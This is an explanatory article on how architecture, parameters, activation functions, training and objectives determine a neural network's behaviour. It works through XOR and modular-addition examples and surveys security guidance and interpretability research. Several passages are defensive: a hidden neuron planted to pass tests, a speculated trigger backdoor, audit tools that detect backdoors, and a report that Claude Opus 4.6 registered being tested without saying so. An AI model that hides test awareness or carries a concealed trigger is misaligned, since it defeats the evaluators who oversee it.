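# How the Components of a Neural Network Determine What It Does

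## The parts of a neural network, worked through by hand

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers. It takes one list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and computes another as output, such as a score for each object that might be in the photograph. Developers write only the general form of the function. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Neural networks recognise faces and filter email, and the large language models behind chatbots are also neural networks.

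The basic unit is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the products. It then adds another number, the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the result. Neurons that take the same inputs and work in parallel form a layer, and the results of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

Five components determine what a network does. The architecture is the fixed plan of the calculations, their order and which parts feed into which. The weights and biases, together called the parameters, are the numbers that fill in the plan. The example below has nine parameters, and a large language model has billions. The activation function is the fixed function that a neuron applies to its weighted sum. The training algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The objective function computes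 the number that this procedure is designed to lower (a loss) or raise (a reward).

People choose the architecture, activation function, training algorithm and objective, and training produces the weights and biases. In practice, the division is a little less clear. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that some developers use an automated search to choose the types and sizes of layers, and even the activation functions, and tune the training settings by trial and error.

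The training data also shape behaviour, but they are not part of the finished network and affect it only through the parameters. In *Machine learning principles*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants developers to understand that data and labels (the answers attached to training examples) "determine the logic" of a model. A single label is enough to demonstrate this later on.

### A network with two hidden neurons

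Suppose two sensors watch the same door and each reports 0 or 1. A small network should output 1 when the sensors disagree and 0 otherwise. This function, called "exclusive or" (XOR), is a standard first example because it is about the simplest task that needs a hidden layer.

The two inputs are x1 and x2. The first hidden neuron computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and the second computes h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The output is y = h1 − 2·h2. The activation function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), turns negative values into zero and leaves all others unchanged, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

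When both sensors read 0, the first neuron's sum is 0 and the second's is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 0. When only one sensor reads 1, the sums are 1 and 0, so h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and the output is 1. When both read 1, the sums are 2 and 1 and the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0, so the network gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

The solution comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. Its general form is y = w·g(Wx + c) + b, where g is the activation function. The four weights into the hidden neurons, in W, are all 1. The two hidden biases in c are 0 and −1, the two output weights in w are 1 and −2, and the output bias b is 0. The architecture is the formula with these nine numbers unspecified, and changing the numbers can change what the network does.

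The first neuron outputs the sum x1 + x2. The second has a bias of −1, so it stays at zero until the sum passes 1. After that, its output weight of −2 lowers the result faster than the first neuron raises it. As the sum goes from 0 to 2, the output therefore rises to 1 and falls back to 0. *Breaking Through*, a chapter of a university course on neural networks, explains this as a change of coordinates. The four input points become three points (h1, h2), namely (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1), and a straight line can separate (1,0) from the other two. No straight line can separate the original points this way, because the two where x1 and x2 differ are at opposite corners of a square.

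### Taking parts away

If we remove only the activation function, the output becomes (x1 + x2) − 2·(x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x1 − x2.

| Inputs | Wanted | Full network | Without ReLU | Without the bias of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Without ReLU, three of the four outputs are right, but no choice of parameters can make all four right. With no activation function, the network's output always has the form a·x1 + b·x2 + c. The outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) therefore add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the outputs for (1,0) and (0,1). For XOR, the first sum must be 0 and the second must be 2. The function of this form with the smallest squared error outputs 0.5 for every input.

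Adding more layers does not help either, because a straight-line function of a straight-line function is still a straight-line function. *Deep Feedforward Networks* makes the general point that such a network cannot represent an interaction between two inputs. In the network, x1 has the same effect on the output whatever the value of x2, but in XOR the effect of x1 reverses when x2 changes.

Without the bias of −1, the two hidden neurons compute the same thing, so the output becomes h1 − 2·h1 = −h1, and the four results are 0, −1, −1 and −2. This time, different weights can fix the network without a bias. If the first neuron computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and the second computes ReLU(x2 − x1), their sum is the absolute difference between the sensor readings, which is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. Biases are still necessary for other tasks. A ReLU network without biases outputs 0 whenever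 all its inputs are 0, so it could never output 1 to indicate that both sensors read 0.

The two networks have the same architecture and activation function but different parameters, and they agree on every input in the task. If each sensor reads 0.5, however, the first network adds the readings to get 1 and outputs 1, which means the sensors disagree. The second subtracts them and outputs 0. Testing only zeros and ones would not have revealed this difference, and neither network contains an error in the usual sense. The four examples don't specify the output for readings between 0 and 1, so the parameters determine it.

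### One step of training

So far we have set the parameters by hand. To show how training finds them, we keep the hidden layer of the first network and start with output weights of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and −2. The network then outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the four inputs, which is correct except at (1,1), where the target is 0.

In that example, the hidden neurons have the values h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Such values, which the network computes anew for each input, are called activations. The output is y = 1·2 − 1·1 = 1. The objective here is the loss ½(y − target)², which is zero for a perfect answer and grows with the square of the error. For this input, the loss is 0.5.

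The training algorithm uses the rate at which the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. If the output rises a little, this loss rises at a rate equal to the error, y − target, which is 1. If the first output weight rises a little, the output rises h1 times as much, so the loss rises at the rate 1·2 = 2. For the second output weight, the rate is 1·1 = 1. These rates, (2, 1), form the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction by subtracting from each weight its rate times a small step size.

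With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and −1 − 0.1 = −1.1. The output for (1,1) is now 0.8·2 − 1.1·1 = 0.5, and the loss drops from 0.5 to 0.125.

The step also made the output for (1,0) worse. The hidden values for that input are 1 and 0, so the output equals the first output weight, and it has fallen from the correct value of 1 to 0.8. The step was calculated from (1,1) alone, but the outputs for both inputs depend on that weight. If training continues with only (1,1), each step halves the remaining error, and the weights settle at 0.6 and −1.2. The network is then right about (1,1) but outputs 0.6 instead of 1 whenever the sensors disagree. If each step instead uses the total loss over all four inputs, the weights approach 1 and −2, though they take about 150 steps to come within 0.01 of those values.

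The step size and the labels both affect the result. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the first step overshoots. The weights become 0 and −1.5, the output for (1,1) goes from 1 to −1.5, and the loss more than doubles, to 1.125. The labels matter at least as much. If someone had entered the target for (1,1) as 1, the starting network would have had no error on any of the four examples, so every gradient would have been zero and training would not have changed the weights. The finished network would compute "at least one sensor reports 1", and the training record would show a loss of zero.

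Gradient descent is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, when each step uses one example or a small random batch. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and some optimizers, such as Adam and Muon, are more elaborate than SGD. Many training runs also apply weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every step. Language models mostly train on cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the model gives a high probability to the right next word, and later on rewards for whole answers.

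### Backpropagation

The output weights were the easy case because they act directly on the output. Deeper parameters act on it through everything that comes after them. When Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the limits of single-layer networks in 1969, there was no widely known method for training the hidden layers that remove those limits. Backpropagation became that method. It works out the rates one layer at a time, starting from the output and moving backwards.

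For the earlier input (1,1), with output weights 1 and −1, the loss rises at a rate of 1 as the output rises. The first hidden neuron feeds the output through a weight of 1, so the loss also rises at a rate of 1 as h1 rises. The second feeds it through a weight of −1, so the loss falls at a rate of 1 as h2 rises. To go back through the activation function, we multiply each rate by the slope of ReLU, which is 1 where a neuron's sum is positive and 0 where it is negative. Both sums are positive here, so the rates don't change, and the rate for the second neuron's bias is −1. A step of 0.1 against that rate would raise the bias from −1 to −0.9. This would raise h2 from 1 to 1.1 and lower the output from 1 to 0.9, which would reduce the loss.

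Backpropagation saves computation by reusing the rates calculated for one layer to find those for every parameter in the layer before it. A single backward sweep therefore gives the whole gradient with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network. The obvious alternative, changing each parameter slightly and running the network again, needs a separate run for every parameter, which is tedious with nine parameters and impractical with billions.

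For the other three inputs, the second neuron's sum is −1 or exactly 0, where the slope of ReLU is 0 (at exactly 0, this is a software convention). Those examples therefore cannot change the neuron's own weights and bias. If its bias had started at −3, its sum would have been negative for all four inputs, and training on them would never have changed its weights or bias.

Starting values also matter because if both hidden neurons begin with identical weights, biases and output weights, their gradients are identical and they remain copies of each other throughout training. Together, the two copies can compute only what one neuron could, and one ReLU neuron cannot produce XOR because its output never falls as its weighted sum rises. Developers therefore usually make the initialization, the set of values before training, random.

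### Width, depth and the network in use

Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Extra width gives the network's response more bends. If the door gets a third sensor, the task becomes to output 1 when an odd number of sensors report 1, and 0 otherwise. The two-neuron network, applied to the sum of all three readings, gives −1 when all three report 1, but the right answer is 1. Adding a third hidden neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), with an output weight of 2 corrects the error by bending the line back up. More sensors can be handled the same way, by adding more neurons. According to *Breaking Through*, a single hidden layer is enough for this task with any number of inputs, and can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes.

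That statement assumes enough neurons, and the number needed can be very large. Adding layers often takes fewer neurons than widening a single layer. In the tent network described earlier, the output rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 as the sum of the inputs goes from 0 to 2. Suppose this output is doubled and fed, in place of the sum, into a second copy of the network. As the sum goes from 0 to 1, the doubled output rises from 0 to 2, and the second copy produces a complete tent. As the sum goes from 1 to 2, the doubled output falls back to 0, and the second copy produces another tent. Each further copy doubles the number of tents, so ten copies in a row, with 20 hidden neurons in total, produce 512 tents, or 1,024 straight pieces. In a single hidden layer, each ReLU neuron adds at most one bend, so the same zigzag would need at least 1,023 neurons.

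Manino and colleagues describe a neural network as a chain of simpler functions. Some have the form Ax + b (weights times inputs, plus biases), and others apply an activation function to each value. The transformer, the architecture of most language models, adds other kinds of layer.

After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and using the network requires only the forward calculation, without targets, a loss or gradients. An assessor who receives only the finished network therefore has its architecture, activation function and parameters. The objective and training algorithm affect the finished network only through the parameter values, and the assessor cannot tell from those values alone which objective produced them.

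Some systems keep training on their users' data after release, which is called continual learning. The NCSC warns that this can make a model lose correct behaviour, especially at the edges of its competence, and advises treating a retrained model as a new one. The drop from 1 to 0.8 is a small example of this loss. Tests run before the training step are not reliable evidence of how the network behaves after it, even on inputs that were not in the new training data.

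A network running on a computer also differs slightly from its mathematical definition, because computers round numbers. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides a number by one plus its absolute value. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as the input rises. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual default in machine-learning software, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, and an input about three millionths larger gives a slightly smaller result. Differences of this size can add up over many operations, and they are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that assume exact arithmetic.

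Such proofs are hard to obtain. A typical one would show that changing an input by less than a certain amount cannot alter the network's answer. Two ReLU neurons have at most four combinations of "zero" and "above zero", and within each combination the network is a straight-line function that one can check on paper. Twenty neurons may have about a million combinations. The general problem is NP-complete for the most popular architectures and properties, which means that no known method is both complete and fast in every case. Specialised tools have nevertheless handled some networks of more than a million neurons. Tools that examine the actual program code, including its rounding, are much further behind. Across 912 test cases, eight such tools averaged 11% correct verdicts and 3% incorrect ones.

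### Why security bodies ask about these choices

Someone assessing ordinary software can read the source code. The nearest equivalent in a neural network is a list of numbers that no person wrote, which is a large part of why official guidance includes questions about the choices behind them.

The NCSC describes an attacker's knowledge on a scale from "closed box", where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the decisions, to "open box", where the attacker has the architecture, weights and biases. Anyone who has the nine numbers of the first door network can work out in a minute that two readings of 0.5 will set it off, while an attacker without them has to search for readings that work. Partial knowledge also helps. If a company announces that it built its product on a particular public model, an attacker can develop an attack on that model and then try it on the product. The NCSC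 accepts that openness has benefits, and asks developers to weigh them against this risk before they publish. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), also sorts attacks partly by what the attacker knows.

A model's size affects its security as well as its performance. Architecture and the number of parameters set its capacity, the complexity of what it can express. A model with too little capacity performs poorly. If it has too much for the available data, the NCSC says, it may memorise training examples, behave unreliably over a larger share of possible inputs, and give attackers room to hide things. The last risk can be shown by adding a third hidden neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), to the door network, with an output weight of 100. When each input is 0 or 1, this neuron outputs zero, so the network still passes every test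 it passed before. But readings of 1 and 1.5 now produce 49.5 instead of −0.5.

A change like that needs access to the stored model. RAND's *Model Manipulation* compares it with altering the source code of a conventional program, and lists insiders, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers among the ways in. In 2026 the NCSC published a paper that treats such tampering as one of seven classes of attack, which Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* lists. Attackers may probe a model to learn its characteristics, or invert it to reconstruct the data behind it. They may poison that data, corrupt the training itself, or tamper with the inputs, the stored model or the hardware it runs on. Most of the five components appear somewhere on that list. Poisoned data and malicious training affect the parameters before they are final, while the model's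 files can be manipulated afterwards. The NCSC paper says that conventional security controls remain the foundation, that many defences specific to machine learning are still immature, and that malicious training and hardware attacks in particular need more research.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls on developers to protect confidential weights and to check that a model's outputs do not let users reconstruct its non-public parts. It also tells them to release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of a file, with any model components they share. A hash made before the tampering would expose the extra neuron in the door network. It would not help against the wrong label, because a badly trained network still has a valid hash. Tracing the wrong label requires a record of how the parameters were produced, which the G7 countries' cyber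 security agencies included in the list of ingredients for AI systems they published in May 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, each model's entry should describe how its weights were produced, along with the model's properties and limitations.

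## A network that learned clock arithmetic, read from its weights

We could explain every weight in the door networks because we chose the weights ourselves. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance what any particular weight does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's method from its parameters and activations. They have come furthest with small networks that do one kind of arithmetic.

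Modular addition is addition on a clock face. Five hours after 10 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. On a clock with 23 hours, numbered 0 to 22, 5 + 20 is 2, the remainder after dividing 25 by 23. The usual notation is 5 + 20 = 2 mod 23.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) were the first to decode a network trained on this task, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their network was a small transformer that added mod 113. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how the neurons of a simpler network, which adds mod 23, combine to give the right answer. We start with the simpler network because it is easier to follow.

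### From two numbers to 23 scores

The network takes two numbers, x and y, and computes a score for each of the 23 possible answers. The answer with the highest score wins. There is one hidden layer of 512 neurons, with ReLU as the activation function and no biases. The score for answer j is a sum over all the neurons:

score(j) = sum over m = 1 to 512 of v_m(j) · ReLU(u_m(x) + u_m(y))

Neuron m has 23 input weights, u_m(0) to u_m(22), one for each hour on the clock. It adds the weight for x to the weight for y and applies ReLU. It then multiplies the result by its 23 output weights, v_m(0) to v_m(22), one for each possible answer. With 512 neurons, the network has 512 × 46 = 23,552 weights.

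The architecture gives each hour its own weight, so before training the network has no information that 5 comes next to 6, or that 22 comes next to 0. He and colleagues trained the network on all 529 possible sums, using cross-entropy loss and AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay), until it got every one right.

### Cosine waves in the weights

Plotted in order from 0 to 22, the input weights of a trained neuron trace a cosine wave, and so do its output weights:

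u(j) = α · cos(2πkj/23 + φ)

v(j) = β · cos(2πkj/23 + ψ)

Both sets of weights in a neuron have the same frequency k, which is the number of complete waves around the clock and a whole number from 1 to 11. The two waves have heights α and β. The phases φ and ψ are angles that shift the waves along the clock, and He and colleagues found that the output phase ψ is always twice the input phase φ. Four numbers (a frequency, two heights and a phase) therefore describe a neuron's 46 weights almost perfectly.

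Across the layer, all 11 frequencies occur, the heights are nearly equal, and the phases within each frequency group spread evenly around the circle.

Cosines suit the task because adding hours becomes adding angles. Each hour advances the wave by k/23 of a full turn, so after 23 hours it is back where it started, and the wrap-around needs no special treatment.

### How noisy votes produce the right answer

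The calculation is simplest with x² in place of ReLU. Write A for the angle 2πkx/23 + φ and B for 2πky/23 + φ, and set the heights to 1. The neuron's sum is cos A + cos B, and its square is

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B) + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B

The useful term is cos(A + B), because A + B contains x + y. Without the activation function, there would be only one wave for x and another for y.

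A + B also contains the phase φ twice, so the output phase has to be doubled. Multiplying cos(A + B) by the neuron's output weight, cos(2πkj/23 + 2φ), produces the term ½cos(2πk(x + y − j)/23), which doesn't contain the phase. This term is highest when j is the correct answer, whatever the neuron's phase, so it adds up across neurons. Most of the rest still depends on the phase.

A single neuron is a poor guide to the answer. Its activation is one number, which can only scale its fixed output wave up or down, so a neuron with positive activations always gives the same answers the highest scores. For example, when three neurons of frequency 1 with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° receive the inputs 5 and 20, their activations are 0.785, 0.052 and 0.433. Their output waves are highest at answers 0, 15 and 8, but the sum of the three waves peaks exactly at the correct answer, 2, with a score of 0.635.

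Answer 2's lead is small, since answers 1 and 3 each score 0.611. Other frequencies widen it. A frequency-5 wave that peaks at 2 falls to a fifth of its height at 1 and 3. It nearly peaks again at 11 and 16, but the frequency-1 wave is well below zero there. All the frequencies peak together only at 2. He et al. describe this as majority voting.

Some of the noise remains. The terms ½cos 2A and ½cos 2B also contain the phase twice, so the output weights remove the phase from them too. This leaves waves that peak at 2x and 2y and are half as high as the useful one. For x = 5 and y = 20, these false peaks are at 10 and 17 (40 mod 23).

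Eleven waves of height 1, one for each frequency, add up to 11 at their common peak and to −0.5 everywhere else. Halving these values for the false peaks gives the scores for 5 + 20:

| Answer | Wave for x + y | Wave for 2x | Wave for 2y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 11 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 10.5 |
| 10 | −0.5 | 5.5 | −0.25 | 4.75 |
| 17 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| Any other | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |

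He and colleagues proved this result for an idealised network with x² as its activation function, equal heights, the same number of neurons at each frequency and perfectly balanced phases. Softmax would turn these scores into a probability of 99.3% for answer 2. Larger weights multiply all the scores by the same factor, and doubling the scores takes the probability above 99.99%. When x and y are equal, the false peaks fall on the correct answer and raise its score to 22.

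To check that the spread of frequencies and phases matters, the same researchers built versions with 128 neurons and a fixed overall scale. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four, and below 10⁻¹³ with all 11. Another version kept every frequency but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle. Its loss was 4.82, which is worse than the loss of about 3.1 from giving all 23 answers equal probability.

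### Replacing ReLU after training

Using x² above simplifies the mathematics, but He and colleagues also tried it on the real network. They trained the network with ReLU, then replaced ReLU with other functions without changing any weights.

| Activation function after training | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | 100% | 0.00000001 |
| \|x\| | 100% | 0.000 |
| x² | 100% | 0.000 |
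| x⁴ | 100% | 0.00003 |
| eˣ | 100% | 0.00065 |
| x | 4.1% | 4.2 |
| x³ | 3.6% | 3.9 |

With the last two functions, the network did no better than guessing, which would be right once in 23 times, or 4.3%. The failure is less surprising for x, since using it amounts to removing ReLU, which also broke the door network. But x³ also fails even though it is non-linear, while the exponential works even though it looks nothing like x².

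The symmetry of the functions explains this. An even function, such as x² or |x|, has the same value for 3 and −3, while an odd function, such as x or x³, changes sign. ReLU combines both, because ReLU(x) = ½(x + |x|). For an input of 3 this gives ½(3 + 3) = 3, and for −3 it gives ½(−3 + 3) = 0.

When two neurons of the same frequency have input phases half a turn apart, their weighted sums are s and −s, because shifting a cosine by half a turn reverses its sign. Their output phases are twice as far apart, a full turn, so their output weights are identical. The pair multiplies those weights by ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), which equals |s| because the odd part of ReLU cancels. (The second door network had a pair like this, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1).) With x or x³ in place of ReLU, the pair contributes nothing. Since the phases spread evenly around the circle, nearly every neuron has such a partner,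 so with those functions only what is left from imperfect cancellation reaches the output. The exponential does not cancel completely because it has an even part, ½(eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

This tolerance depends on the network's particular weights. The first door network does not share it. If we use |x| as that network's activation function, it outputs −2 when both sensors read 0. The tolerance also doesn't imply that the functions are interchangeable during training. He et al. report that training with x² is often unstable, because a few neurons with well-aligned starting phases grow much faster than the others and dominate the output.

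An assessor should therefore check the activation function along with the weights. Changing ReLU to x³ in this network lowers accuracy from 100% to 3.6% but leaves all 23,552 weights the same, so a hash of the weights alone would not reveal the change.

### How the starting values choose the frequencies

Before training, a neuron's weights are random. Any list of 23 numbers can be written as a constant plus waves with the 11 frequencies, so each neuron starts training with a little of every frequency and ends with only one.

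He and colleagues analysed this competition for networks with small starting weights and x² as the activation function. Early in training, each frequency within a neuron grows almost independently of the others. Its input height α grows at a rate proportional to 2αβ·cos D, and its output height β at a rate proportional to α²·cos D, where D is the phase mismatch, 2φ − ψ. Training also rotates the two phases until the mismatch disappears.

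A frequency grows fastest if it starts with large heights and a small mismatch. As its heights increase, it grows faster still, so the frequency that leads early soon becomes much larger than the others. He and colleagues compare the starting values to lottery tickets. They proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal heights, the one with the smallest mismatch very probably becomes the largest. They found the same phase alignment and rapid growth in ReLU networks, though faint waves also appeared at multiples of the main frequency.

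Which frequency each neuron learns depends on the network's random starting weights, and with 512 neurons, at least one learns each frequency. A different random start would assign different neurons to each frequency, so the two networks' weights would differ almost everywhere, even though both networks added correctly.

### Does one reading carry over to other networks?

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues decoded used far fewer frequencies, relying on five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) of the 56 available for addition mod 113. The embedding, a table of weights that turns each input number into a list of values, contained sines and cosines at these frequencies. Attention and the feedforward layer combined them into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, and the output weights turned those into scores that were highest for the right answer.

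A pattern in the weights does not prove that the network uses it, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. They also replaced the network's scores with a formula made only of the five waves, and the loss on sums outside the training data fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. These tests were part of a study of delayed generalization, in which a network learns its training examples long before it can solve new ones.

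Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the method to other operations, including combining the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. They concluded that all their networks used one general algorithm, but that which components each network learned, and in what order, varied with the random start. Reading one network was therefore not enough to know the details of another.

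Even the general algorithm was disputed. Chughtai and colleagues had supported it with interventions like those of Nanda and colleagues, but these demanding tests did not rule out a rival explanation. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Stander and colleagues later trained networks on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

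McCracken and colleagues argue that the competing accounts of modular addition describe variants of one method. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, though the boundaries of each group are gradual, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups share. They found this pattern in transformers and in plain networks of one to four layers. The number of frequencies depended on the architecture. Plain networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned all the frequencies, while adding layers or a trainable embedding reduced the number sharply.

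### How far this has got in large language models

The clock network can be given only 529 possible sums, so an assessor can learn all its answers by testing every one, without reading its weights. A complete reading would be much more useful for a large language model, which has far too many possible inputs to test, but no such reading exists. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

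Hilton was responding to a more optimistic essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had widely taken this as a sign that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, but Cammarata argues that they had mostly misread the evidence. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job when he counts their positive and negative responses separately. He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

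In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a follow-up from Goodfire with firmer measurements, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A second model could use these descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is progress, but the descriptions work best for a neuron's strongest responses, and knowing when single neurons respond falls far short of a formula for every output. In a forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures.

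Two of the largest research teams have moved away from trying to read networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team, which includes Neel Nanda, was turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more.

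Some newer tools translate activations instead of explaining weights. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but its output did not mention it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be faithful, so the researchers checked such findings by other methods. The tool also needs an activation to translate, so it may not reveal a hidden behaviour whose trigger no one has tried.

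Weights can still help in that situation, even if they are only partly understood. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took open models that had been trained further to add hidden behaviours, including backdoors, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The differences helped an auditor find the added behaviour. This comparison requires a copy of the model from before the further training, which an assessor of a commercial product may not have.

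## The same arithmetic task with one design choice changed at a time

He and colleagues trained their clock network on every sum it could receive. If researchers hold back most of the sums, a network can get all its training examples right and still fail on the rest. On small arithmetic tasks, it often starts to answer the unseen sums correctly long after its training accuracy reaches 100%, which researchers call grokking. Grokking is useful for studying design choices because two networks can learn the same examples but differ in when, or whether, they learn the rule.

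Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied the depth, architecture, activation function and weight decay of networks that add mod 97. Of the 9,409 possible sums, they used 1,882 (20%) for training and kept the other 7,527 for testing. Their baseline was a plain network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained with SGD. Its activation function was GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The network had memorized its training examples by step 1,000. Its test accuracy stayed at about 20% for thousands of steps, then rose sharply and passed 99% at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps. (Manir and Rupa describe 20% as near chance, but guessing among 97 answers would be right about 1% of the time.)

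Useful structure can form well before test accuracy rises. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with one hidden layer to add mod 97 and saved a copy of each when it first reached 99% accuracy on its training examples. These copies got almost none of the test sums right. Swaroop then read the main frequency and phases of each neuron from its weights and replaced the weights with ideal waves with the same frequency and phases. The rebuilt networks answered 85% of the test sums correctly, averaged over 15 runs, while the same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%. Swaroop supplied the shape of the waves and made them equally high, but the original networks had already largely learned the frequencies and phases.

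### Weight decay and the length of the delay

Once a network has memorized its examples, the loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. A common explanation of grokking is that the general method can reach the same low loss with smaller weights than memorization needs, so weight decay gradually pushes the network toward it. This explanation is not settled, and *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists several competing ones.

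Manir and Rupa tested seven amounts of weight decay, with three runs each, on a plain network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons.

| Weight decay | Timescale (steps) | Runs that generalized | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 333,000 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 0.00005 | 67,000 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 33,000 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 6,700 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3,300 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
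| 0.002 | 1,700 | 0 of 3 (did not memorize) | – |
| 0.005 | 670 | 0 of 3 (did not memorize) | – |

The timescales come from the formula (1 − β)/(ηλ), where η is the step size (0.03 here), λ is the weight decay, and β is the momentum, the share of each step that carries over into the next (0.9 here). Kim (2026) derived it for linear models in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* and found that it also matched the delay in modular addition. In the three rows where every run generalized, the delay is about seven times the timescale. At that ratio, the weakest setting would need more than two million steps, but Manir and Rupa stopped at 400,000, so those networks may have needed longer. The networks that failed at the strong end of the weight-decay range did not learn even their training examples within 60,000 steps.

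The results for a transformer were less regular. No run generalized at a weight decay of 0.01, and the mean delay fell from 202,667 steps at 0.1 to 35,333 at 0.5. It then rose to 44,000 at 1.0 and 65,333 at 2.0, and fell to 24,000 at 5.0, the highest value tested. Manir and Rupa chose 5.0 as the best setting, but the mean delay over five runs was 50,800 steps at both 1.0 and 5.0.

Weight decay shrank the transformer's weights by 0.5% per step and the plain network's by about 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. The transformer's weight decay coefficient of 5.0 is 5,000 times the plain network's best value, but that comparison is misleading because the two networks used different optimizers and step sizes.

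Weight decay also affects whether a network memorizes wrong labels. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained networks on 80% of the sums mod 113 after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random numbers. Without weight decay, the network memorized every training label, including the wrong ones, and got none of the test sums right. With weight decay of 0.0001, it answered almost all the test sums correctly but still reproduced the wrong labels. At 0.0005, it answered the test sums correctly and no longer reproduced the wrong labels. At 0.001, training failed.

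The network trained at 0.0001 would worry an assessor most, because it would pass a test on new sums while giving wrong answers to about 1,000 of the sums it was trained on. The result at 0.0005 is encouraging, but random errors are hard to store because they have no pattern. If an attacker deliberately trained the network to give the same wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears, that behavior may be easier to store, and weight decay may not remove it.

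### When the loss rounds to zero

Without weight decay, networks trained on small datasets often never generalize. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this partly to rounding. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its cross-entropy loss further by scaling up all its scores by the same factor. This doesn't change any answer, but the scores keep growing.

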